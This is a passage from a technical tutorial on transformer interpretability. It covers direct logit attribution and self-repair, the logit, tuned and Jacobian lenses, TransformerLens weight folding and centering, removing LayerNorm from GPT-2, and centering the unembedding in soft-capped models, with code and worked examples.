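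Rushing and Nanda then asked whether the same thing happens with single heads on ordinary text. They replaced each head in Pythia-1B, one at a time, over a million tokens of its training data, and repeated the experiment on other models. They define self-repair as the part of the expected drop that doesn't happen, so if a head's attribution is 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Replacing many of the heads in later layers led to some self-repair, but the amount varied enormously from token to token, and sometimes the correct logit rose. For some heads with sizable attributions, the attribution on a given token barely correlated with the effect of replacing the head.

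The final normalization caused a surprising share of this self-repair. Because Pythia's blocks are parallel, only the normalization comes after a head in the last block, yet these heads also showed self-repair. For one such head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where its attribution was highest. The standard deviation fell in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, and in every case when they set it to zero. Across models, the normalization made up for around 30% of a head's attribution. They regard this figure as a rough indication, because ratios of such noisy quantities are hard to average.

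MLP neurons that cancel part of a head's output accounted for more of the repair. In Llama-7B, on the tokens where one late head had its highest attributions, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases. Different prompts involved different neurons, so it would be wrong to picture a dedicated backup circuit. Much of what looks like repair may be a side effect of putting the model into states that don't occur in normal use.

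### Output that later heads erase

Elhage and colleagues had suspected that some components delete what others wrote. The MLPs of GPT-2 small have 48 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so space in the stream is scarce and clearing it would be useful. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of this deletion in GELU-4L, a four-layer model in the style of GPT-2.

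Janiak and colleagues tracked how much of each component's output was still present in the stream at later layers, using the ratio $x\cdot c / \lVert c\rVert^2$, which is 1 if the stream $x$ contains all of the output $c$ and 0 if it contains none. Over 300 samples of training text, the ratio for head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2) stayed near 1 through layer 1 and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of L0H2's output. When the researchers hid that output from the value vectors of those six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to it.

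The attributions still add up in such a model, but reading L0H2's term without the others is an error. L0H2 gets a large positive term and the erasing heads get large negative ones, and these mostly cancel. Across pairs of likely next tokens, L0H2's attributions and those of the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70.

Janiak and colleagues used this to build misleading examples. They found tokens whose unembedding lined up with L0H2's output and wrote four prompts that make those tokens the natural continuation. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with " bottom". Attribution shows L0H2 favoring " bottom" over " top", so a student could easily conclude that the head uses the context about the cupboard. But when they fed L0H2 unrelated text instead of the prompt, its attribution stayed the same, while the other heads with high attributions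 lost theirs, as expected if they were using the prompt. L0H2 favors " bottom" regardless of the text, and later heads remove most of that preference.

This is one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues don't claim to know how common such heads are. Their advice is easy to follow, though. A constant preference like L0H2's tends to cancel out when a student averages over prompts with different correct answers, which is a second reason to run each sentence with both names, as the demo does.

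### The logit lens and its successors

Direct logit attribution unembeds each component separately. The logit lens instead unembeds the running total after each block:

$$\mathrm{lens}_l = \mathrm{LN}_f(x^{l})\,W_U$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using the largest GPT-2. The top guesses were sometimes nonsense in the earliest layers, then became words of roughly the right type, and often matched the model's final output well before the last layer. In one exception, a text used the word "plasma" and then set up an exact repetition, but "plasma" became the top guess only in the very last layers.

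In TransformerLens the function is `accumulated_resid`. With `apply_ln=True` and its default settings, it recomputes $\sigma$ for every layer, whereas attribution uses the final $\sigma$ throughout, so the two methods give different numbers for the same vector. In the made-up model, the embedding's attribution is 0.5. If the embedding alone has a standard deviation of 0.5, the logit lens gives a gap of 2 there, larger than the final gap of 1.5. A student therefore can't recover a layer's attribution by subtracting one lens reading from the next.

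The documentation introduces the readings as what the model "believes" at each point. Its example follows the rank of " road" in the chicken prompt, where 0 is the top guess. The rank is 4442, 382, 982, 1160, 408, 145, 78 and 387 at the inputs of the eight blocks, and 6 at the end. The change from 78 to 387 may only mean that the seventh block wrote something for the eighth to use, which the unembedding was never meant to decode. So the ranks don't necessarily show that the model nearly had the answer, lost confidence and recovered.

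The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers represent words in the same way as the last layer. This works tolerably in GPT-2 but badly elsewhere. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's tuned lens trains a linear map with a bias for each layer to translate the stream into the form that best predicts the final output. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), critics argue that a lens trained this way picks up correlations and tends to skip ahead to the final answer when the model is still on an intermediate step.

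The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures causal effects instead. It asks how a small change to the stream at layer $l$ would change the final stream at the same and later positions, and averages the answer over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t'}}{\partial x^{l}_{t}}\right] \quad (t' \ge t), \qquad\quad \mathrm{Jlens}_l = \mathrm{LN}_f(J_l\, x^{l})\,W_U$$

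Here $x$ is a column vector when multiplied by $J_l$. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens, which *U-Space* (2026) describes as treating all the remaining layers as if they did nothing. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting. Along with the numbers, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

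The Jacobian lens partly corrects the assumption that only direct effects count. Because multiplying by $J_l$ is linear, one could split $J_l x^l$ into components as before, and each would also get credit for its typical effect through later layers. That typical effect is an average over 1,000 prompts, so it can differ from the effect on a particular prompt. A derivative also describes small changes, whereas removing a component is often a large one. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes a similar limit for any linear lens. Such a lens could in principle correct for rescaling and for later attention heads that amplify or cancel a head's output, but it can't account for a head whose output starts to favor the answer only after an MLP has transformed it.

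The new lens also assigns directions only to single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, after which the readings become predictions of the next token. *U-Space* mentions a variant, the R-Lens, which changes how the derivatives are computed and gives cleaner readings in earlier layers.

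### Checking an attribution by intervention

People who teach direct logit attribution seldom present it as proof. The stated plan in the TransformerLens demo is to "skimp on rigour" and look for suggestive evidence, starting from the output, the easiest part of a model to understand, and working backwards. For this purpose the errors may not matter much. Dividing by one fixed $\sigma$ leaves the ranking of components on a prompt unchanged. Rushing and Nanda add that someone searching for a circuit needs to know which components matter, not exactly how much, and that a few usually matter far more than the rest. Even if self-repair hides 70% of a large effect, the remainder tends to stand out. McGrath and colleagues make the same point about automated searches, noting that compensation is usually incomplete.

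This defense is convincing for components that attribution ranks highly, as long as someone then tests them. It doesn't cover components that attribution misses because they work through others, which a student can find only by intervening more widely. Intervention results can also be ambiguous. If removing a head with high attribution changes nothing, the head could be important but have a good backup, or it could be another case like L0H2.

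Comparing three numbers helps to tell where a disagreement comes from. This continues the earlier code and removes the attention output of block 9:

```python
mary = model.to_single_token(" Mary")
john = model.to_single_token(" John")

def gap(logits):
    return (logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]).item()

def remove(out, hook):
    return out * 0

def keep_scale(scale, hook):
    return cache[hook.name]

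layer = ("blocks.9.hook_attn_out", remove)
norm = ("ln_final.hook_scale", keep_scale)

predicted = terms[labels.index("9_attn_out")].item()
frozen = gap(logits) - gap(model.run_with_hooks(prompt, fwd_hooks=[layer, norm]))
actual = gap(logits) - gap(model.run_with_hooks(prompt, fwd_hooks=[layer]))
```

`predicted` is the attribution. `frozen` is the drop when the final $\sigma$ keeps its original value, so any difference between the two comes from later layers changing their output. `actual` is the drop when $\sigma$ changes too, so any difference from `frozen` comes from the final normalization. In the made-up model, with the MLP responding, the three numbers would be 2.0, 1.0 and 0.7.

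Setting the output to zero keeps the code short, but Rushing and Nanda recommend against it because it disturbs $\sigma$ the most. Copying in the same layer's output from an unrelated prompt of equal length is safer. The prediction is then the difference between the attributions of the original and replacement outputs, both computed with the original $\sigma$. If `predicted` is large and `frozen` is small, the next step is to check which later attributions changed. Negative terms that shrink toward zero suggest erasure, and positive terms that grow suggest backup.

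## Folding and centering the weights around normalization layers

The attribution code for " Mary" and " John" loaded GPT-2 with `fold_ln=True`, one of two TransformerLens options that rewrite the weights around normalization layers. `fold_ln` moves each LayerNorm's learned constants into the next layer. The other option, `center_writing_weights`, removes the mean from everything that layers add to the residual stream. Both are on by default in version 3's compatibility mode and in the older loading class, whose source code appears in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026). They change numbers that students look at without changing GPT-2's predictions.

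### Moving the gain and bias into the next layer

In GPT-2, the output of a LayerNorm always goes straight into a linear layer. This is the query, key and value matrices in attention, $W_{in}$ in the MLP, and $W_U$ at the end of the model. Write $\hat x = (x - \mu)/\sigma$ for the vector after LayerNorm has subtracted the mean and divided, and let the next layer have weights $W$ and bias $b_W$. Then

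$$\mathrm{LN}(x)\,W + b_W = (\hat x \odot w + b)\,W + b_W = \hat x\,\underbrace{\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W}_{W'} + \underbrace{b\,W + b_W}_{b'}$$

Multiplying by $\mathrm{diag}(w)$ multiplies row $k$ of $W$ by the gain $w_k$. TransformerLens stores $W'$ and $b'$ in place of $W$ and $b_W$ and discards $w$ and $b$. The next layer's output stays exactly the same for every input.

GPT-2 small has 25 LayerNorms, two in each block and one at the end. The first one in a block feeds 36 matrices (queries, keys and values for 12 heads), and each matrix absorbs the same gain. TransformerLens then replaces the LayerNorm with `LayerNormPre`. A comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026) describes it as "just the 'center and normalise' part of LayerNorm", so it still subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

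TransformerLens's `fold_ln` also centers $W'$, which its name doesn't suggest. It subtracts each column's mean from every entry in that column, so that the column sums to zero. This doesn't change the output because the coordinates of $\hat x$ also sum to zero.

With RMSNorm, only the gain can be folded into the next layer's weights, because there is no bias and the coordinates of the normalized vector don't generally sum to zero. TransformerLens' reference page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* therefore tells users to switch off bias folding and column centering for RMSNorm models.

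### Removing the mean from everything that writes

LayerNorm begins by subtracting the mean, so adding the same number to every coordinate of its input does not change its output. In GPT-2, every layer reads the residual stream through a LayerNorm, and so does the unembedding. The mean of the stream therefore never affects a prediction.

An attention head writes $z\,W_O$ to the stream. The mean of that vector depends only on $z$ and the mean of each row of $W_O$, so subtracting the row means makes the mean of the output zero for every possible $z$:

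$$W_O \leftarrow W_O - \frac{1}{d}\,W_O\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of $d$ ones. TransformerLens does the same to $W_{out}$, $W_E$, $W_{pos}$ and the output biases. (The reference page's entry for `center_writing_weights` lists `W_out` twice and leaves out `W_O`, presumably by mistake.) All 26 vectors that add up to GPT-2's final residual stream then have mean zero, so the stream has 767 usable dimensions rather than 768.

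Nanda, who wrote the original explanation of this step, doubted that it helped: "Why is removing this dimension useful? I have no idea!" One of at least two answers is that it makes lengths and angles in the residual stream reflect what the layers can read. The vectors $(11, 9)$ and $(9, 11)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so they look nearly identical, but LayerNorm turns them into $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which are opposites. In a centered model, the stored vectors already point in opposite directions, and the length of any residual vector is exactly $\sigma\sqrt d$. How much this matters in GPT-2 depends on how large the means are, which a student can measure on the original weights.

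The other answer is speed, since the faster RMSNorm can then replace LayerNorm. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* reports that this makes inference 2% to 12% faster. It also checks whether the swap is valid by tracing the LayerNorm's input back through the network. The trace can pass through multiplication by a constant, and through an addition if every branch passes. It can stop at a linear layer, because centering that layer's weights makes the mean of its output zero. A ReLU or softmax feeding the LayerNorm directly rules out the swap, as does joining two vectors end to end. Every LayerNorm in GPT-2 passes, since only embeddings and linear layers write to the residual stream.

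### One vector through both norms

Suppose a normalization layer receives $x = (3, 1, -1, 1)$ and has a gain of $(2, 1, 1, 1)$ and no bias. The next layer adds up the four coordinates, so its weights are all ones. Folding multiplies the gain into those weights, giving $(2, 1, 1, 1)$. Centering then subtracts their mean, 1.25, giving $(0.75, -0.25, -0.25, -0.25)$.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of $x = (3, 1, -1, 1)$, which is 1, to get $(2, 0, -2, 0)$. It then divides by the standard deviation, $\sqrt 2$, to get $\hat x = (\sqrt 2, 0, -\sqrt 2, 0)$. RMSNorm divides $x$ by $\sqrt{(9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4} = \sqrt 3$ without subtracting the mean.

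| Weights | Output with LayerNorm | Output with RMSNorm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain applied separately, then ones | $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ | $7/\sqrt 3 \approx 4.04$ |
| Folded: $(2, 1, 1, 1)$ | $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ | $7/\sqrt 3 \approx 4.04$ |
| Folded and centered: $(0.75, -0.25, -0.25, -0.25)$ | $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ | $2/\sqrt 3 \approx 1.15$ |

Folding is safe with either norm, but centering the folded weights is safe only with LayerNorm. With RMSNorm, centering them removes $5/\sqrt 3$ from the output, which is 1.25 times the sum of the normalized coordinates, and that sum was part of what the layer read. Centering the writing weights is also unsafe with RMSNorm, because it would change $x$ to $(2, 0, -2, 0)$ before normalization and reduce the output from 4.04 to 1.41.

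A student who learned on GPT-2 that "the mean doesn't matter" learned a property of LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean. Llama and most current models don't subtract it, so they can store information in the mean of the residual stream as in any other direction.

### What becomes simpler

After folding, one matrix describes what a layer reads. Suppose a student wants to know how strongly an MLP neuron in block 8 responds to what a head in block 3 writes. With the original weights, the calculation is $W_O\,\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W_{in}$, and the student can easily forget the gain, $\mathrm{diag}(w)$. With folded weights, it is $W_O W'_{in}$, up to the division by $\sigma$.

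A deeper reason to fold is that neither a gain nor the matching row of $W$ means much by itself, because halving one and doubling the other leaves the model's behavior unchanged. In the worked example, the original weights treat all four coordinates alike, and only the folded weights show that the layer gives the first coordinate twice as much weight as the others. A student who ranks a neuron's inputs by the size of the original weights could get the order wrong. Nanda thinks it never makes sense to treat the gain and the matrix as separate objects.

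Folding $w$ into $W$ is right for studying what a finished model computes, but anyone studying training needs the two separate, because the optimizer updated them separately and $W'$ alone doesn't show how each changed.

### Two false conclusions

LayerNorm still includes a division after the weights are folded, and that division is what makes it hard to analyze. Folded weights can give the impression that normalization is gone, because the result looks like a chain of matrices.

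Suppose a component adds $v = (0, 2, 0, -2)$ to the vector $x$ from the worked example. The dot product of $v$ with the folded weights $(2, 1, 1, 1)$ is zero, so a student would predict no change in the output. But the component makes the vector longer. The new vector is $(3, 3, -1, -1)$, and its standard deviation is 2 instead of $\sqrt 2$, which alone lowers the output from 1.41 to 1.

Students may also mistake the stored weights for the ones OpenAI trained. GPT-2 uses a single matrix for embedding and unembedding, so in HuggingFace's version $W_U$ is the transpose of $W_E$. Folding multiplies the final LayerNorm's gain into $W_U$ but not into $W_E$. A student who sees that the two differ in a processed model could conclude that they were trained separately. The processed model also has an unembedding bias, which the original lacks. Similarly, GPT-Neo's queries, keys and values have no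 biases, so TransformerLens creates some to hold the folded LayerNorm bias.

Loading the model a second time with `from_pretrained_no_processing` settles any such question.

### Are attributions from the original weights wrong?

The TransformerLens page on compatibility mode recommends processed weights for the logit lens and direct logit attribution, on the grounds that the original weights "produce different (wrong) attributions". A student could take this to mean that attribution only makes sense after folding.

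The formula for a component's attribution shows otherwise. The gain can multiply either the component or the unembedding direction $\delta$, and the result is the same:

$$\frac{\big((c - \bar c)\odot w\big)\cdot \delta}{\sigma} = \frac{(c - \bar c)\cdot (w \odot \delta)}{\sigma}$$

The left side uses the original weights and applies the gain explicitly. The right side uses the folded weights, since $w \odot \delta$ is the folded unembedding direction. If we split $x$ in the worked example into the components $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$ and treat the output as a logit, both methods give attributions of 2.12 and −0.71, which sum to 1.41. A student who uses the original weights but forgets the gain gets zero for both attributions.

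TransformerLens's `logit_attrs` makes exactly this omission on an unfolded model. The following code continues the " Mary" and " John" example, where `terms` holds the attributions from the folded model:

```python
raw = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing("gpt2")
_, raw_cache = raw.run_with_cache(prompt)

raw_parts = raw_cache.decompose_resid()
scaled = raw_cache.apply_ln_to_stack(raw_parts)[:, 0, -1]
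delta = raw.W_U[:, mary] - raw.W_U[:, john]

without_gain = scaled @ delta
with_gain = scaled @ (raw.ln_final.w * delta)
```

`with_gain` should match `terms` up to rounding, while `without_gain` is what `logit_attrs` would return for this model. So the warning correctly describes the helper function but not the weights. A comment in the loader's source code explains the problem better, saying that unembedding directions are misleading without folding because the LayerNorm weights change the map from the residual stream to the logits.

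For the logit lens, TransformerLens's own documentation contradicts the blanket claim. According to its notes on `accumulated_resid`, applying the model's final norm and then its full unembedding, including the bias, works with `fold_ln` on or off. Folding matters only to people who multiply by `W_U` directly and leave out the bias.

### Tools that depend on the processing

Some tools need unfolded weights. Tuned Lens, the library for the trained version of the logit lens, includes in its documentation a tutorial on how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1754 to 17" with a later year. The tutorial loads GPT-2 through TransformerLens with `fold_ln=False` because, according to a code comment, the lens applies the final LayerNorm itself. Using a complete LayerNorm with a folded unembedding would apply the gain twice. In the worked example, the effective weights would be $(4, 1, 1, 1)$ and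 the output would be 4.24 instead of 1.41.

The tutorial still leaves `center_writing_weights` at its default, which is on. The lens is a linear map trained on residual vectors. The pretrained lens was probably trained on HuggingFace's GPT-2, whose residual vectors have nonzero means, but the tutorial gives it vectors with zero mean. The final LayerNorm cancels this difference only if the lens maps a vector of equal coordinates to another such vector, which its training doesn't guarantee. The effect may well be small, but setting `center_writing_weights=False` as well would remove the doubt.

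Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned features. A typical feature takes a dot product with the activation, adds a bias and outputs the result if it is positive. Suppose a feature has weights $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and a bias of −3. On $x = (3, 1, -1, 1)$ it outputs 1. GPT-2 treats the centered version, $(2, 0, -2, 0)$, the same as $x$, but there the feature's sum is −1, so it stays off.

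Whether an autoencoder is affected depends on which activation it was trained on:

| Activation in GPT-2 | After `fold_ln` | After `center_writing_weights` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream | unchanged | loses its mean |
| Attention and MLP outputs | unchanged | lose their means |
| LayerNorm output | $\hat x$ instead of $\hat x \odot w + b$ | unchanged |
| Queries, keys, attention pattern | unchanged | unchanged |
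| MLP neurons | unchanged | unchanged |

The table omits value vectors and `z` because a different setting, `fold_value_biases`, changes them. An autoencoder trained on MLP neurons works with either version of GPT-2. One trained on the centered residual stream also works on the original model if the student first subtracts each vector's mean. But a student with only the centered model can't restore the means for an autoencoder trained on the original, because centering removed them from the weights. People who publish autoencoders can prevent mismatches by stating how they loaded the model. Users can also compare the reconstruction error on both versions, since a much higher error on one suggests that the autoencoder was trained on the other.

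### Models that TransformerLens leaves unfolded

`fold_ln` assumes that a linear layer follows each norm, and centering assumes that every component reading from the residual stream first subtracts the mean. For some models, the loader logs a warning and turns this processing off.

OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes each layer's output rather than its input:

$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(\mathrm{Attn}(x)\big)$$

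An addition follows the gain, so there is no next matrix to absorb it. The matrix before the norm, $W_O$, can't absorb the gain either, because rescaling the columns of $W_O$ would change the number that RMSNorm divides by. Centering fails because the attention layer reads $x$ directly, without subtracting its mean, so the mean can affect the result. TransformerLens switches off both `fold_ln` and `center_writing_weights` for OLMo 2.

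The original 2017 transformer and BERT use a different kind of post-norm. They normalize the sum, as $\mathrm{LN}(x + \mathrm{Attn}(x))$, and the result goes both to the next layer and into the next sum. Folding the gain into the next layer's weights would remove it from the next sum.

In mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral, a small linear layer called a router chooses which MLPs, called experts, process each token. The loader warns that the norm's weights "can't be folded" in these models but doesn't explain why. Mathematically, they can be, since the router and the experts all start by applying linear maps to the same normalized vector, and the norm's weights could be folded into each of those maps. One possible reason for caution is that rounding errors can change the router's choice. The loader also recommends unprocessed weights for any model loaded at 16-bit precision, where folding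 adds rounding errors.

Shortformer-style models, a variant that TransformerLens supports for small research models, keep position out of the residual stream. They add the position embedding $p$ after the LayerNorm, just before multiplying by $W_Q$ and $W_K$. A query is then $(\hat x \odot w + b + p)\,W_Q$. Folding the gain $w$ into $W_Q$ would also scale $p$, which the original model doesn't do. Centering $W_{pos}$ would also change the queries, since no LayerNorm comes between $p$ and $W_Q$. The loader turns off all such folding and centering for these models.

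OLMo 2 and mixture-of-experts models have a final norm that feeds the unembedding, and TransformerLens could safely fold its gain into $W_U$. But `fold_ln` turns folding on or off for the whole model. When it is off, `logit_attrs` leaves out the final gain, and the student has to multiply it in by hand. The logged warning doesn't include this step.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Folding cannot absorb the division by $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ were the same for every token, LayerNorm would be linear and could fold entirely into the neighboring weights. Nanda guessed that the division mostly keeps the numbers stable and does little useful computation, but added that this could easily be wrong.

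Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried to turn GPT-2 small into such a model. The method replaces $\sigma$ with its average over 16 prompts. Doing this to every LayerNorm at once broke the model, and further training couldn't repair it. Heimersheim instead removed them one at a time, starting with the norms before the MLPs, and trained briefly after each removal. GPT-2 uses the same LayerNorm for queries, keys and values, but the model was more sensitive to removing it for the values, so Heimersheim removed it for the values separately. The first token of a text also needed its own constant until near the end of the process, because its residual vector is much longer than the others.

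The best run used roughly 500 million tokens and took about two hours on one GPU. The resulting model, without LayerNorm, had a cross-entropy loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, compared with 2.966 for GPT-2 with LayerNorm given the same extra training. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850, respectively. Heimersheim estimates that a loss increase of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million, a noticeable but not severe decline.

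Students can download the resulting model, but loading it into TransformerLens takes an extra step. HuggingFace's GPT-2 code always runs a LayerNorm, so the released model disables it with a trick that Apollo Research, where Heimersheim worked, describes in a forum post. The constant under LayerNorm's square root, normally tiny, is set to $10^{12}$, and the gain is set to $10^{6}$. The layer then divides by almost exactly a million, whatever the input, and multiplies by a million. TransformerLens overwrites the constant with its own value when it loads the model. Unless the student sets it back to $10^{12}$, as the code under the post does, the normalization returns and its output is a million times too large.

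*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. The larger models needed an extra penalty during training to keep $\sigma$ similar across tokens. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) takes a different approach. It blends each norm with a fixed linear map and uses one shared coefficient to shift every blend gradually from the norm to the map. The table gives losses on OpenWebText, and every model in it was trained further on that data.

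| GPT-2 size | With LayerNorm | One-by-one removal | Gradual removal, final norm kept | Gradual removal, no norms left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Removing LayerNorm raises the loss only slightly at every model size, and the increase doesn't grow with the model. Longer training didn't close the gap for one-by-one removal, so LayerNorm seems to contribute a little. Some failures don't show up in the OpenWebText average. On The Pile, GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 130 after one-by-one removal, compared with 2.47 with LayerNorm. Its median loss was close to the original's, so nearly all of the increase came from a few texts on which the model was extremely overconfident. The gradual method avoided this, with losses of 2.53 and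 2.65.

Heimersheim takes the results as evidence that the common practice of treating $\sigma$ as a constant probably doesn't hide important behavior. That is plausible, but the experiments show that GPT-2 can learn to work without the division, not that the original GPT-2 makes no use of it. Some of the evidence suggests that it does. Earlier researchers had found "confidence neurons" in the last MLP, which have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. Like the vector $v$ in the example above, they raise $\sigma$, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less certain. Replacing the activations of three such neurons with their averages raised the loss in GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, which was also more confident overall. A student who treats $\sigma$ as fixed would conclude that these neurons do nothing.

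The models without LayerNorm differ internally in other ways. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's residual vector grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stays between roughly 300 and 500, like those of other tokens. The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55% to 45%. A circuit found in one of these models may therefore not exist in standard GPT-2.

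Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching with a fraction of the compute, but its estimates for the residual stream are poor. Removing LayerNorm did not improve these estimates, so other nonlinearities must be responsible for the errors that researchers had blamed on LayerNorm.

Unlike the other norms, the final norm prevents training from lowering the loss by lengthening the last residual vector, because it cancels any change in that vector's length. Kanavalau and colleagues show that without it, whenever the right token is already ahead, a longer vector increases the logit differences and lowers the loss, so training keeps stretching the vector. To remove the final norm, they had to add a penalty that holds the vector's length near a fixed target. When they kept the final norm and removed the others, the validation loss of a small model trained on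 children's stories was about 1% worse. The linear maps that replaced the other norms then fold completely into the next layer's weights, leaving no division, and the model generated text up to 18% faster.

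## Centering the unembedding matrix

Folding and centering the writing weights leave GPT-2's logits as they were, up to rounding. Another default setting, `center_unembed`, changes all of them. It averages the columns of $W_U$ over the vocabulary and subtracts that average from every column:

$$\bar u = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v u_v \qquad\quad u_v \leftarrow u_v - \bar u$$

Here $u_v$ is the column for token $v$, and $V$ is 50,257 for GPT-2. If $r$ is the normalized final residual vector, every logit at that position falls by the same amount, $s = r\cdot\bar u$. The softmax cancels it:

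$$\frac{e^{\ell(v)-s}}{\sum_u e^{\ell(u)-s}} = \frac{e^{-s}\,e^{\ell(v)}}{e^{-s}\sum_u e^{\ell(u)}} = p(v)$$

The probabilities therefore stay the same, and so does the cross-entropy loss. The shift $s$ differs from position to position because $r$ does.

The loss does not hold GPT-2's average logit at any particular value. Its gradient with respect to a logit is $p(v)$ for a wrong token and $p(v) - 1$ for the right one. These gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the loss never pushes the average logit up or down. In HuggingFace's GPT-2, even the top token's logit is often −30 or lower, and a student can't infer the model's confidence from that value.

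Centered logits are easier to interpret. When the average over the vocabulary is zero (which also requires centering any unembedding bias), a token's logit is

$$\ell(v) = \log p(v) - \frac{1}{V}\sum_u \log p(u)$$

This is how far the token's log probability lies above the vocabulary's average.

Students can easily confuse this step with the centering inside `fold_ln`, which also changes $W_U$. `fold_ln` subtracts each column's mean over the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, which is safe only with LayerNorm. `center_unembed` subtracts each row's mean over the vocabulary, which is safe with RMSNorm too because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. This holds wherever a model adds its position embeddings, so centering would also work for Shortformer-style models, although the older loader in TransformerLens skips this step for them and warns that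 "this can't be done".

### What centering does for attribution

TransformerLens gives attribution as the reason for this step, because centering makes users less likely to be misled by "components that just add something to every logit". A made-up vocabulary of three tokens shows the problem. Two components contribute these amounts to the logits:

| Component | " Mary" | " John" | " the" | " Mary" after centering | " Mary" minus " John" |
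| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

With the original weights, A looks more than twice as important to " Mary" as B. The logits are 7, 4 and 4, so " Mary" has a probability of 0.91. But removing A leaves that probability unchanged, while removing B lowers it to 0.33. After centering, A correctly gets an attribution of zero.

Taking the difference between two logits also removes A's contribution, and it doesn't require changing any weights:

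$$(u_a - \bar u) - (u_b - \bar u) = u_a - u_b$$

The attributions for " Mary" over " John" in GPT-2 are therefore the same with `center_unembed` on or off. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses the same kind of logit difference to measure interventions.

Centering and taking differences can give different results. Suppose a component of GPT-2 raises " Mary" and " John" by 3 each and leaves the other tokens alone. The average over 50,257 tokens barely moves, so the centered attribution to " Mary" is still 3, even though the component doesn't help GPT-2 choose between the names. Or suppose a component lowers 40,000 implausible tokens by 1 each. The average falls by 0.8, so " Mary" gets a centered attribution of 0.8 while its probability hardly changes. The average counts every token equally, but most of the vocabulary is irrelevant to any given prompt. A difference is the better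 choice when the prompt has a natural wrong answer to compare with, and centering is more useful when it doesn't.

### Models that cap their logits

Shifting every logit is harmless only if the logits go straight into the softmax. Gemma 2, an open model from Google, first passes each one through

$$f(\ell) = 30\,\tanh(\ell/30)$$

This is called soft-capping, and it keeps every logit between −30 and 30. Small logits hardly change (10 becomes 9.6), but large ones end up much closer together.

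Suppose a model has only two tokens, with logits of 40 and 30. Centering would change them to 5 and −5.

| | Logits before the cap | Logits after the cap | Gap | Probability of the second token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights | 40 and 30 | 26.1 and 22.8 | 3.3 | 3.7% |
| Centered weights | 5 and −5 | 4.95 and −4.95 | 9.9 | 0.005% |

The centered model's predictions would be far more confident than the original's. Both models would still rank the tokens in the same order, because the cap preserves the order of the logits. A student who checked only the top prediction would miss the error, so the comparison has to use log probabilities.

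With the cap, the average logit also affects the output probabilities. Suppose a component adds 5 to both logits in the example. Without it, they would be 35 and 25, which the cap turns into 24.7 and 20.5. The gap would be 4.2 instead of 3.3, and the odds about 69 to 1 instead of 26 to 1. The component makes the model less certain, but its attribution to the logit difference is zero because attribution splits up the logits before the cap. So in a capped model, neither centering nor taking differences justifies ignoring a component that raises all logits equally.

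In both the older loader and TransformerLens 3's compatibility mode, TransformerLens switches `center_unembed` off for capped models and logs a warning. However, the older class's `process_weights_` method, which processes a model already in memory, centers the unembedding by default without checking for a cap, so users should pass `center_unembed=False` for capped models. In version 3, the check reads the cap from `model.cfg.output_logits_soft_cap`. If the code that sets up a new architecture doesn't fill in that field, centering goes ahead without a warning. This is an easy omission to make, and llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, needed a patch to read the cap for Gemma 4.

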